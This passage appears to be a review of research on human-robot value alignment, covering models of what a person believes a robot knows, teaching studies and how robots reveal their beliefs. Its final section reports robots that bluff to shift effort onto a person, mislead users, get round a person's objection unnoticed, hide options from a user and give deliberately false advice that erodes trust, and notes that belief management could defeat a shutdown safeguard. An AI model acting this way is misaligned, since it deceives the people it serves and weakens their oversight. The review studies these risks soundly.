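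Each model in the experiment was also simpler than b_H(b_R), because it covered how the robot moves but not what the robot believes about the person's goal. The researchers had made sure that every participant understood the robot, so the experiment didn't test whether a program can recognise that someone is mistaken.

### A simulated person who estimates the robot's belief

In 2026, Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, dropped the assumption that the person knows the robot's belief. They start from the equations of Fisac and colleagues, but their simulated person chooses her actions using her own estimate, b_H(b_R), in place of b_R. She can't see b_R, so she works it out from the robot's actions with a particle filter. Here is how that would work with the mugs:

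1. She starts with 100 candidates for the robot's belief. Suppose their probabilities for the shelf are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. After each turn, she applies the robot's own update rule to every candidate. When she puts a mug on the shelf, a candidate of 0.05 becomes 0.32 and a candidate of 0.5 becomes 0.9.
3. She weights each candidate by how likely a robot with that belief would be to do what the robot did next. The robot in the model never slips, so if it puts a mug in the cupboard, every candidate that is now above 0.5 gets a weight of zero. Only those that started below 0.1 survive, which is about ten of them.
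4. She draws 100 new candidates from the survivors in proportion to their weights, so each of the ten appears about ten times. Li and colleagues draw them at evenly spaced intervals, which stops chance from dropping too many candidates.

One mug in the cupboard is therefore enough to show her that the robot had not understood. But she learns only that its belief is below 0.5, because every belief below 0.5 leads to the same action.

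She then has to combine the candidates into a single estimate. The formula Li and colleagues give for this doesn't work as written, because it multiplies her probability for every objective by the same number, which cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Averaging the surviving candidates would be a natural fix.

The larger problem is that the robot can't observe b_H(b_R), which it would need to know to interpret her actions correctly. Li and colleagues replace it with b_R, both when the robot chooses an action and when it updates its belief. They argue that the two will be equal once the algorithm has converged. Until then, the robot assumes that the person already knows b_R, which she is still using the particle filter to estimate. It would make the mistake with the mugs, because it uses the same update that lowered the shelf's probability from 0.32 to 0.037. The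 filter makes the simulated person more realistic, but the robot doesn't use the filter's results to choose actions or update its belief.

### Agreement about a belief that may be wrong

Li and colleagues tested their method in ChefWorld and in a grid where the person likes some features and dislikes others. They compared it with three alternatives. The first, from Malik and colleagues, assumes the person is perfectly rational. The second is a version of that method that allows for her mistakes but leaves out what she thinks the robot believes. The third, oDec-AIRL, learns how the players behave without an explicit model of the person.

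The new method gave the highest average reward in the larger cooking games, which had eight recipes with five ingredients and ten recipes with six. The method that assumed the person was perfectly rational did worst there, because it discarded objectives as soon as the person made a mistake.

All the people in these experiments were simulated, and each result is an average of ten runs. The simulated person's behavior also depended on the algorithm. If the algorithm had a value function for the pair's joint actions, she used it, and otherwise she ignored what the robot did. The comparisons therefore don't separate the effect of a better robot from the effect of a more helpful person.

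A further test in ChefWorld measured how long it took for the person's estimate of the robot's belief to match that belief. At first, the robot gave every recipe the same probability, while her estimate was random. With β = 10 the two agreed after about 80 steps, with β = 5 after about 140, and with β = 1 after about 260. With β = 0.5 they kept fluctuating and never agreed, because she acted too randomly for the robot to learn from her, and the robot's confused actions then gave her little information about its beliefs.

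Eighty turns is a long time for a person to cook with a robot that doesn't understand them. The main comparisons used β = 1 and ran for only 200 steps, which was too few to reach agreement at that setting here.

Even a correct estimate of the robot's belief also doesn't guarantee that the robot has learned what she wants. If she worked out that the robot gave the shelf a probability of 0.32, she would be right, but the robot would still put the mug in the cupboard. Li and colleagues point out that her actions must keep distinguishing her objective from other possible objectives for as long as the robot is learning. Each mug she puts on the shelf multiplies the robot's odds in favour of the shelf by nine, but if she stops, the odds stop growing.

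The test showed this gap too. With β = 10, the person and the robot agreed more closely about the robot's belief than with β = 5, but the robot became less sure of the right recipe. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people are worse at producing actions that teach. Another possible explanation is that two recipes can share the same best next ingredient. Someone who almost never makes mistakes will choose it for both recipes, so the robot learns almost nothing. Someone who makes more mistakes will choose it more reliably for the recipe where the alternatives are worse, so the choice gives the robot some information. In Hadfield-Menell's simulation of routes through a grid, the robot also learned best when it assumed a middle level of rationality.

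### Rewards and instructions as predictions

A person can also be wrong about what the robot can do or how it plans. This matters even if she only gives it an instruction, because she chooses her words based on what she believes about the robot. In the example in *Goal Alignment* (2023), a person specifies only that the robot should make tea and leaves out everything else she expects from the result.

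Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, apply this idea to reward functions. A person has expectations, such as states that the robot should reach or avoid, and writes a reward function that she predicts will make the robot meet them. The reward function is *misspecified* if a robot that maximizes it in the real world could violate one of her expectations. A reward function that is right for the world as she understands it can therefore still produce the wrong behaviour.

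Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Suppose a person believes the left switch is safe, when the safe one is actually on the right. She rewards the robot for pressing the left switch, and it ends up in the unsafe state. A reward for pressing the right switch would produce the outcome she wants, but she would reject it because she thinks that switch is dangerous. No reward function is therefore both acceptable to her and able to produce the outcome she wants. They conclude that a robot can't always solve the problem by inferring a single "true" reward function, because in such cases none exists.

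The example works because the robot can't act after pressing a switch, so only the press can earn a reward. If she could reward the safe state itself, the robot would find the right switch despite her mistake. But people often write their own ideas about how to do a task into the reward, and those ideas may depend on false beliefs about the robot.

In their solution, the robot infers her expectations, assuming it knows her mistaken model of the task. If one of the best plans in her model visits a state, she can't want the robot to avoid it, since otherwise she would have rejected the reward. If she wants the robot to visit a state, every best plan in her model must visit it. The robot uses these rules to list the states she might want it to avoid and those she might want it to visit, then looks for a plan that satisfies both lists in the real world. If there isn't one, it asks her about the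 states that cause the conflict.

The tests used grids of up to 144 squares in which the simulated person had a slightly wrong map, for example one that left out a moving walkway. The robot needed between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average, depending on the grid. A simplified version of *inverse reward design*, a method that treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, violated between about one and six expectations on average. The program took the answers from the correct lists, so the tests don't show how well real people would answer the questions.

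The weak point is the assumption that the robot knows exactly what the person is mistaken about. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) allows for a set of possible mistakes. In its example, a tourist who doesn't know that the city has a metro asks for a route to an art museum. She expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. Even if she wants to see both, she has no reason to say so, because she thinks every route goes that way.

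Tulli and colleagues' robot considers each map the person might have in mind and finds the places that every route on that map passes through. It treats these as places the person may want to visit, and asks about them only when it can't find a route that includes them all. In simulations on 8 × 8 grids, it needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for asking about every such place in three of the four environments. The team has not yet tested it with people.

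A designer can sometimes avoid the mismatch by changing the robot's surroundings. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024) measures the difference between the final state a person expects and the one the robot achieves, then looks for changes to the surroundings that reduce it, such as removing a hose.

Language models can also struggle to work out goals that a person has left unsaid. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, created 500 planning problems in which the person had false beliefs about the starting situation and the robot knew only some of her goals. They gave several open-weight models the person's plan and asked them to list all her goals. None of the models asked a question first, but their instructions were to answer straight away.

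They then told the models to ask questions before answering. In the block problems, this raised the share of fully correct answers from Gemma, a 26-billion-parameter model, from 13% to 42%. But Qwen's share fell from 52% to 37% in problems about planetary rovers, and after asking questions both models more often added goals that the person didn't have. Another language model played the person, and it sometimes gave false answers and often simply listed the goals. Because the tested models are small, the results are also little evidence of how the strongest systems would do.

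Mistaken beliefs can also distort a person's feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives the example of someone who evaluates code and overlooks a security vulnerability. Inferring her values from her ratings can produce a reward function that favours vulnerabilities. If the system has an accurate model of how she forms beliefs about what she sees, it can sometimes recover the right reward function from the same ratings.

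Someone who gives a demonstration has to predict what the robot will learn from it. The online study in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle with coloured tokens. In each of up to 25 rounds, they showed it three tokens and wrote down what they meant to teach. The robot saw only the tokens, so someone who wanted to teach it about large tokens but showed three small ones taught it "small" instead.

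People who received no score for their teaching reached 68% of the maximum on average, compared with 81% for those whose score reflected whether the robot had learned what they intended. Yet when participants rated whether they had a correct idea of how the robot learned, every group averaged only 2.1 to 2.3 out of 5, and the group that taught best had the lowest average.

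## How a robot can show the person what it has understood

One remark from the robot could have prevented the trouble with the mugs. After the person put the first mug on the shelf, the robot gave the shelf a probability of 0.32, but she thought the robot's estimate was about 0.9, so she sat down. If the robot had told her that it still expected to use the cupboard, she would probably have put a second mug on the shelf, which would have raised the robot's estimate to 0.81.

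A robot that is learning many things at once can't usefully report all of them. Suppose that plates and glasses also belong on the shelf:

| Object | Robot's probability for the shelf | What she thinks that probability is | What she would do if the robot told her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs | 0.32 | 0.9 | Start teaching again |
| Plates | 0.95 | 0.5 | Stop teaching |
| Glasses | 0.5 | 0.5 | Carry on as before |

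If the robot reported whatever it was least sure of, it would talk about the glasses, and she would learn nothing new. To work out that the mugs and plates are worth mentioning, it needs an estimate of what she thinks it believes. Besides helping the robot interpret her actions, a second-order model can therefore help it choose what to reveal, so that she teaches it what it still doesn't know.

She will form an estimate even if the robot reveals nothing on purpose. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, looked at twenty studies of people teaching robots. Some of the robots did not learn at all, but people still adjusted their teaching in response to the robots' scripted gaze and apparent responsiveness. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, interviewed nine observers and found that they drew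 conclusions about a learning robot's goals, knowledge, decision-making and way of learning.

### Examples for an observer who makes mistakes

An early version of the idea reverses the roles in inverse reinforcement learning, so that the robot has an objective and a person tries to infer it by watching. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, applied this to a simulated self-driving car whose passengers need to know how cautiously it drives. Passengers learn almost nothing if the car changes lanes on an empty road, because a cautious car and an aggressive one would do the same. They learn a good deal if it speeds up to merge in front of another car.

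The program models a passenger who starts with a probability for each objective the car might have and updates these probabilities after each example. It chooses each example from 21,216 highway situations, picking the one in which the car's behaviour would most raise the passenger's probability for the true objective. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no further example would help.

The choice of examples depends on how the modelled passenger reasons. A perfect reasoner would rule out every objective under which the car's path was not exactly the best one. For her, the program chose a single example, because every other objective would have led to a slightly different path in that situation. Real people can't make such fine distinctions, so Huang and colleagues also tried several models of a less exact observer. In one, she rules out an objective only if its best path is physically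 far from the one she saw.

People recruited online saw the chosen examples, and the analysis used data from 161 of them. Each person then saw six new situations, picked which of four paths the car would take in each, and rated their confidence. Higher confidence raised their score if they were right and lowered it if they were wrong. People taught with the "physically far" model scored significantly higher than those taught with the perfect-reasoner model. The other inexact models did little better than the perfect-reasoner model.

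However, even the best model did not significantly beat eight examples drawn at random, partly because people overgeneralised. If they saw the car merge in front of someone but never behind, they tended to think it always merged in front, and they did worse on that kind of situation than if they had seen no example of it. When the program also had to cover each type of manoeuvre, it did beat random examples, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random examples with the same coverage did not significantly beat examples drawn purely at random. The number of examples people saw had almost no correlation with how well they did (0.03).

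So a robot can choose what to show a person by predicting how it will affect her beliefs, but it needs a realistic model of how she generalises. The pragmatic robot had the same problem interpreting real teachers in the grid experiment. The car's task was also simpler than a household robot's, because its objective was fixed and the passengers had nothing to teach it.

### Questions that also show what the robot knows

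A robot that is still learning can reveal its beliefs through the questions it asks. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes an arm that puts away dishes. The person wants it to stack them and to carry them close to the table. It learns by showing her two movements and asking which she prefers. So far it has learned that she wants the dishes stacked, but not how high to carry them.

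The robot might learn most by asking the person to compare a low movement that stacks the dishes with a high one that leaves them apart. The difference in height is clear, so her answer will be informative. But she will probably conclude that the robot doesn't know about stacking either.

To predict this, Habibian and colleagues summarise the robot's belief in a short list of numbers, z. For each feature of the task, z contains the average value the robot would produce if it started work now and the spread around that average. They assume that she expects questions to resemble what the robot has learned:

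P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the average and spread of the features across the movements in question Q. The double bars denote the distance between the two lists. She uses this rule and Bayes' rule to infer z from the last few questions.

In their example, the robot is certain that the stacking distance should be 0, and its height has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. We can score three questions against this:

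| Movements in the question | Squared distance from z | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One stacks at height 0.2, the other misses by 1 at height 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Both stack, at heights 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Both stack, and both average height 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The paper uses a question like the last one to illustrate what a robot would ask if its only aim were to reveal its beliefs. Each movement goes high and low at different moments, so she sees that the robot is unsure about height, but her answer tells it nothing. By the formula, however, the middle question reveals more, and her answer to it is also useful. The aims of revealing beliefs and learning from her answer conflict more once the robot is nearly certain, because a question that matches its belief then shows two almost identical movements.

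To balance the aims, their robot chooses the question with the highest value of

information gained about her objective + λ · b_H(z*)

where z* is the robot's actual summary, b_H(z*) is the probability she would give to it after seeing the question, and λ sets how much revealing matters. As the robot learns, there is less left to find out, so the first term shrinks towards zero. The robot therefore starts by mostly asking and ends by mostly showing.

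In tests with 100 simulated people, questions chosen only to inform the robot gave the person no more information about the robot than random questions did. The robot learned no faster from questions chosen only to show the person what it had understood than from random ones. The rule combining both aims did about as well as the better method on each measure. This was partly guaranteed, because the simulated people interpreted questions by the same formula that the robot used to choose them.

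The tests with people are better evidence. In an online survey, fifty people watched questions chosen only to reveal what the robot had learned, and they correctly judged which features it was unsure about. Then ten people taught a real Fetch robot arm with each method. They judged that it had learned equally well with every method, but found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing.

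Another ten people took part in a follow-up with two tasks. In the first task, the researchers secretly prevented the arm from learning which cup to pick up. People who answered the combined questions noticed that it hadn't learned this, while those who answered the purely informative ones were unsure about everything, including what it had learned. In the second, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the arm was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. People stopped after about six of the combined questions, but they answered all twelve of the informative ones because they never felt confident enough to stop.

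That is a practical saving, though it was measured with ten people and there was still some unnecessary teaching. The robot's model of the person is also open-loop, meaning the robot doesn't check it against what she does.

### Speaking up when she has the wrong idea

Callaghan and colleagues built a learner that does check. In their card task, the teacher places a card in one of two bins and the learner replies with a short remark about the rule. They continue until the teacher thinks the learner has learned the rule and tries to end the session. If it hasn't, the session resumes.

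*Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025), an earlier proposal for this line of work, explains why the robot's remarks matter. A robot that chooses its remarks only to speed up its own learning may repeat itself, or ask about one pile while the teacher is working on another. The teacher may then teach it things it has already mastered.

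The 2026 learner allows for two biases in its teacher. The *representativeness heuristic*, the habit of judging by resemblance, makes some teachers keep placing red and blue cards when the rule is about red and blue. *Confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for what fits one's expectations, affects how a teacher interprets the learner's replies. She expects them to be about red and blue, so a remark about diamonds may confuse her.

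The learner keeps several models of the teacher, which differ in how strongly these biases influence her. After each card, it raises the probability of the models that predicted that card. Each model also includes an estimate of what she now thinks the learner believes. The learner uses an interactive POMDP to track these beliefs but doesn't solve it to plan ahead, which avoids most of the computation.

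By default, the learner makes a *confidence statement* about whichever feature of the rule it would gain most from settling, starting with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on how sure it is. If it detects that the teacher is probably wrong about what the learner believes, it adds an *understanding statement*. Using both, the learner might tell the teacher that she seems to be teaching a rule about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill.

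The learner decides when to do this by comparing the probability it gives each feature with the probability it thinks the teacher believes it gives. This comparison produces a score, which, with a single model of the teacher, is the product of the two probabilities and the gap between them. The learner speaks up if the score passes a threshold that the researchers set by trial.

| Learner's probability that the rule is about shape | What it thinks she attributes to it | Gap | Score |
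|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

Multiplying by the probabilities keeps the learner from commenting on features that are probably not part of the rule, but it also gives the largest misunderstanding in the table the lowest score. In the last row, the learner has almost certainly identified the feature while she thinks it has no idea, and it may say nothing. This may not matter much in a short card game, where neither side's probabilities start near 0 or 1, but it could matter for a robot that has learned from someone else while its owner was away.

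Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people to teach a virtual agent on a screen and analysed the data from 30. Three of the others had not understood the task, and the software failed for two. Each person taught three learners in varying order, with a bonus of up to a dollar for ending the session as soon as the learner had the rule:

- one with the second-order model, which gave an understanding statement and a confidence statement together when it detected a mistaken belief;
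- one that gave two confidence statements at the moments when the second-order model would have given its pair;
- one that gave two confidence statements at random moments.

The main measure was each card's informativeness divided by that of the most informative card available. Among cards that followed a single statement, those people gave to both learners that used the model's timing were more informative than those they gave to the learner with random timing. The paper attributes this to timing, but these learners give a single statement when the model detects no sign of a mistaken belief, so the cards that follow may come from moments when people were teaching well anyway.

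The effect of the feedback's content is easier to isolate. After two-statement feedback, people chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for either of the others. The learner with the same timing also gave two statements, so neither the timing nor the number of statements explains the difference. The difference came from the understanding statement, which told the teacher what the learner thought she was trying to teach and what it had not yet ruled out.

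People also rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful, at an average of 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others. But they were no more confident that it was learning, or that it knew the rule when they ended the session. Sessions were no shorter, and people chose cards no faster. They needed somewhat fewer cards than with the learner that shared its timing, but the overall difference between the three learners was not statistically significant. Many said they couldn't tell the learners apart.

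The task was probably too easy for better cards to save much time. With only 24 possible rules, most people found a good enough way to teach any of the learners. The study shows that a second-order model can improve individual teaching choices, but it does not yet show that the model shortens the teaching.

### Explanations in both directions

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses a harder task, in which a person directs three simulated robot scouts across a map of 20 × 20 tiles. The scouts have to find a safe path while balancing four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. Only the person knows how important each goal is. The scouts start by giving each goal a weight of 25%.

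In each round, every scout proposes a move and she accepts or rejects each proposal, so there are eight possible replies. The scouts update their estimate of her weights in two steps. A literal interpretation comes first, in which she is more likely to accept a proposal that serves goals she values. The scouts then allow for teaching by assuming that she knows how the literal update works and tends to choose the reply that would bring their estimate closest to the truth. The full update is:

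θ′ = θ + η · g(m) + 2β₂η² · (g(m) − average of g)

Here θ is the current estimate, m is her reply, g(m) is the direction the literal interpretation would move the estimate, and η is the step size. The average is over all eight replies, each weighted by how likely a teaching person would be to send it. The last term therefore moves the estimate further in whatever way her reply differs from the ones she could have sent, and β₂ sets how strongly she is assumed to teach.

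This update works only if she knows the scouts' current estimate, because otherwise she can't tell which reply would correct it. The scouts help her by proposing the moves they think best under their estimate. If all three propose moves that ignore a suspicious device she cares about, she can see what they have got wrong. Proposals chosen to gain the most information would usually be the ones the scouts were least sure of, and would give her a misleading impression of their values.

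The experiment varied how much the scouts explained:

| | Proposal only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people saw | The proposed path | The path and its main benefit, such as saving time | Benefits, costs and how the scouts' weights were changing |
| Match between scouts' estimate and true weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

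The match is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the scouts rank the goals by importance exactly as she does and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Ignoring ties, 0.2 means that the scouts ordered 60% of pairs of goals correctly, and 0.5 means 75%. The analysis included 135 students, 45 in each group, after Yuan and colleagues removed 13 people whose alignment scores were unusually high or low. Removing them may make the groups look more distinct than they were.

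Both kinds of explanation helped the scouts learn, with no significant difference between brief and full ones. Participants also used sliders to show what weights they thought the scouts were using, which directly measured the human's estimate of the robot's belief. People who saw only proposals got no better at this during the game. Those who saw full explanations were the most accurate, and they were more accurate than those who saw brief ones throughout the second half.

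The full explanation improved people's model of the scouts but did not clearly improve their teaching. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may not have had enough attention left for the extra detail, or that with only eight possible replies, a rough idea of the scouts' values was enough to choose a good one. The game also took about 55% longer with full explanations than with proposals alone.

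All three groups used the same learning algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show whether the teaching step improved on the literal one. It also doesn't show that people taught better *because* they knew what the scouts believed. A brief explanation describes the plan too, for instance by saying that a path is among the fastest, and that would help someone accept the right proposals even if she never thought about the scouts' beliefs.

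### Timing, content or more information

Yuan and colleagues compared more information with less. Callaghan and colleagues kept the number of statements equal for two of their learners, but only one learner could tell the teacher what it thought she was trying to teach. An experiment that isolates the second-order model needs two robots that make the same kind of statement at the same moments, only one of which chooses its statements according to what the teacher already thinks.

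Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) did this in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*. It is the closest thing to a replication of the card study, though not an independent one, since Admoni worked on both. The mistake also has a different source, because several people teach the same robot to set a table and each does not see what the others taught.

Suppose a robot is learning where a cup goes, and there are 16 possible places. While a woman was out, her brother taught the robot enough to narrow them down to 4, but she thinks it has not ruled any out. Mirenzi and Admoni measure this gap in *bits*, where each bit halves the number of possibilities, so the gap here is log₂(16/4) = 2 bits. If she now gives an example that rules out eight places, she will think she has taught the robot one bit, but it may already have ruled out all eight.

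The robot can close the gap by telling the person something it has learned. The second-order robot chooses the true statement about its own belief that it expects to rule out the most possibilities on her list. The comparison robot summarises its average belief in the same way for everyone, so it may mostly repeat what she taught it. In a two-dimensional example from the paper, the chosen statement closes the whole 2-bit gap, while the summary closes 0.68 bits of it.

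In simulations, four teachers took turns, and the researchers counted how many rounds the robot needed to learn her preferences well, for each feature of the task:

| | Rounds per feature |
|---|---|
| Robot picks its own questions | 1.6 |
| Teachers who always know the robot's belief | 0.8 |
| Teachers who miss each other's lessons | 1.1 |
| The same teachers, with second-order statements | 0.95 |

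Summaries helped when there were ten features, but with twenty or more they did no better than saying nothing. Teaching worked better than the robot's own questions because a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit on average, whereas a teacher who already knows what the robot is trying to learn can choose an example that rules out more than half the possibilities.

The trial with people was larger than the card study, with 101 participants. In each block, they taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, taking turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot made its statements by showing two table arrangements and marking the one it believed was better. By the end of a block, the robot's preferences were closer to the true ones with second-order statements than with summaries or no statements.

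Second-order statements had small effects, improving the final result by 0.30 standard deviations over no statements and 0.24 over summaries. If the differences followed a normal distribution, about 62% of people would get a better result with second-order statements than with none. The final result also reflects what the co-teacher taught. On a measure that counted only the participants' own rounds, second-order statements still did better than no statements, but their advantage over summaries shrank to 0.07 and was not significant.

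This suggests that her teaching improves mostly because the robot reports what it believes, and that tailoring the report to her adds little in a task with three objects. The simulations suggest that tailoring matters more when there is more to learn. The robot also never checked its idea of what she thought. It assumed that she learned from each lesson and statement just as it would and, unlike the learner in the card study, didn't use her examples to test this.

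*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) does not use a second-order model. In the study, people taught a physical Franka arm by demonstration. Someone who shows it how to carry a cup may keep the cup upright every time but pass at varying distances from a laptop, perhaps because she doesn't care about the laptop or because she was concentrating on the cup. The robot looks for features that vary widely across her demonstrations, uses a language model to set aside those unlikely to matter, and then tells her, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop."

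People who heard such explanations gave more informative demonstrations than those who had no guidance or only watched the robot act. Merker and colleagues didn't test a robot that also modelled what its teacher believed, so their result doesn't show how much tailoring the explanations to those beliefs would add. An untailored explanation is likely to work well when the teacher doesn't know what she has left out, as with the laptop. If she already knew that the robot was unsure about something, as she did about the glasses, telling her would waste her attention.

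Better teaching has not reliably made people more confident in the robot. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) concludes that systems that combine learning with communication can improve both teaching and trust. But Yuan and colleagues found no difference in trust between their three groups, and the card study found no difference in confidence. In the scouting game, the scouts always eventually reached their destination, so people had little reason to distrust them even when the scouts had misunderstood a person's values.

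## Informing the person or steering her

In Mirenzi and Admoni's table-setting study, the robot worked out which true statement would change its teacher's estimate the most, then made that statement. A robot could use the same calculation to pick whatever would leave her with the belief that suits the robot best. An assistance game seems to rule this out, because the robot earns reward only when she does.

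### Why a shared reward should keep the robot honest

The argument has three premises:

1. The robot and the person receive the same reward, so a lie that costs her something costs the robot just as much.
2. That reward follows her true objective, so the robot can't do well by some other standard while she does badly.
3. She is rational and knows how the robot behaves, so accurate information never leaves her worse off. If she doesn't need it, she can ignore it and act as she would have without it.

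The pair can therefore earn at least as much reward when she knows the truth as when she believes something false.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employee has wishes of his own and the employer has to design incentives around them. In their view, a robot has no such wishes, and its goals differ from the person's only because nobody has managed to write hers down.

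Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove a version of the argument for games in which each player may see only part of the world. If the robot sees nothing that the person can't see, some optimal pair of policies never has the robot hide anything. In an optimal pair where the robot does hide something, it could reveal it instead, and she could deliberately blur the new information and act as before, for the same reward. Policies that involve hiding may also be optimal.

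### A robot with a stake of its own

In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) drop the assumption that the person and the robot share a reward. In their example, the two set a table over two rounds. They take turns in each round, and each can bring up to two plates. Each plate on the table adds 1 to both rewards. Carrying n plates in a round subtracts n² times an effort factor from the carrier's reward. The factor is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person, who doesn't know the robot's factor.

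If she did, the robot would bring two plates each time. It would earn 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, and she would earn 4. Suppose instead that it brings only one plate in the first round. Two plates are worth the effort for someone carrying alone only if the factor is below 1/3, so she concludes that carrying is hard for the robot, and she brings two plates herself in the second round. The robot then earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and she earns 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2.

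This works because she assumes that the robot's actions follow from its objective and are not meant to influence her. Losey and Sadigh call such a person trusting. A fully rational partner would allow for the bluff, but that protects her only if she already expects the robot's effort factor to be low. If she thinks every factor from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely, a single plate still leaves her average estimate at 4/7, so she carries the plates anyway.

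Even if the person trusts the robot, bluffing no longer benefits it once the reward is shared. A robot that received her reward would carry everything, because that gives it 4 and bluffing gives it 2. A robot that received the sum of both rewards would also carry everything, for 6.4 instead of 4.8.

However, designers sometimes have good reasons to give a robot a separate goal. Rehabilitation robots can help too much, so a designer may want the patient to do more of the work. In Losey and Sadigh's user study, ten volunteers balanced a simulated pendulum with a robot that also earned reward for getting them involved. At the start of each trial, the robot pushed the pendulum off balance. The volunteers worked more, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They wrongly concluded that the robot didn't want the pendulum upright. They still rated their understanding of the robot about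 as highly as when it simply helped, so they would have had no reason to complain of being misled.

### A robot that serves the wrong objective

A robot can formally share a person's reward and still compute it from the wrong objective. For example, a person wants a tower four blocks high, but the pragmatic robot knows only the shapes A and L and has become certain that she wants L. When it reaches to put the last block at the side, she pushes its arm away.

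A literal robot with this certainty could only treat the push as a slip. A robot with a second-order model could also conclude that she wants L and misjudged where the arm was going. Its remedy would then be to reassure her, or to reach in a way she won't notice. The robot calculates that placing the block earns 1 and being stopped earns 0, but by her own preferences the placement loses 1. Although the robot is trying to serve her, its model of her beliefs gives it a reason to get round her objection.

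*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies a robot whose objective covers only some of the things a person cares about. At regular intervals she can give it a new objective or switch it off. If she can switch it off in time, the remaining question is how much good the robot can do before she has to. That safeguard depends on her noticing that things are getting worse, and a robot that manages her beliefs could keep her from noticing without tampering with the switch.

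### When hiding something helps her

The third premise can fail even if the robot shares her reward. Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given her more information. They find three reasons for a well-meaning assistant to interfere.

An assistant may have good reason to hide information from a person when it knows something it can't tell her. Suppose she asks her computer for a list of the available versions of a program, and the assistant can remove entries from the list but can't send a message. Six versions are available, and only two work with her other software. If she picks from the full list at random, she succeeds one time in three. If the assistant removes the four that won't work, she always succeeds. Someone who knows that the assistant filters the list this way learns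 more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, that avoids it. They also prove that the assistant doesn't need to remove anything if it can talk to her freely, though they point out that real conversation takes time and can go wrong.

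The assistant may also shape her beliefs to find out what she wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers for a job. She cares a great deal whether a computer has graphics processors and only a little about the brand of its main processor. Neither computer has graphics processors, so her choice will reveal only her favourite brand. If the assistant makes one look as if it has them, her choice reveals the preference that matters, and the assistant can use it when it later chooses for her. This does leave her with a false belief, and she would surely rather have been asked. Emmons and colleagues prove that the trick is unnecessary when the two can talk freely in both directions, but they are interested in assistants that make so many decisions that asking about each would be a burden.

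The last reason is that she makes mistakes. She has to choose between two settings. One is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. She can learn which is better and by how much from a full manual, or only which is better from a short summary. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. When she learns from the manual that the better setting is worth only 1, she picks the wrong one 27% of the time. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 and picks the wrong one only 2% of the time.

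In a simulation with five products, Emmons and colleagues varied how carefully the person chose. When she chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her.

They avoid the word "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. That is a lot to expect a person at home to know. In the studies of teaching, people often misjudged even what a robot had learned.

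### A false belief that pays both of them

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, give a case in which the robot shares the team's reward and still does best by giving false advice. A person and a robot search buildings for threats. The robot scans each building first, then advises her whether to put on protective gear, which is heavy and slow. Combining their figures for injury and lost time gives these rewards:

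| | She wears the gear | She goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | −61 | −110 |
| No threat | −50 | −6 |

She follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to her trust in it, and otherwise does the opposite. Suppose her trust is 1/3 and the robot is certain there is a threat. If it tells her to wear the gear, she wears it one time in three, and the average reward is −94. If it tells her she doesn't need the gear, she wears it two times in three, and the average reward is −77.

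She then finds the threat and counts the advice as a failure. In the model, her trust of 1/3 stands for 50 units of good experience against 100 of bad. A failure adds 20 to the bad, so her trust falls to 50/170, or 0.29. She now thinks the robot is worse at detecting threats than it is. This belief makes the next piece of false advice work better, with an average of −75 if there is a threat again. Honest advice would have raised her trust to only 0.375. It would take six correct pieces of advice in a row to bring her trust above one half, where honesty starts to work better.

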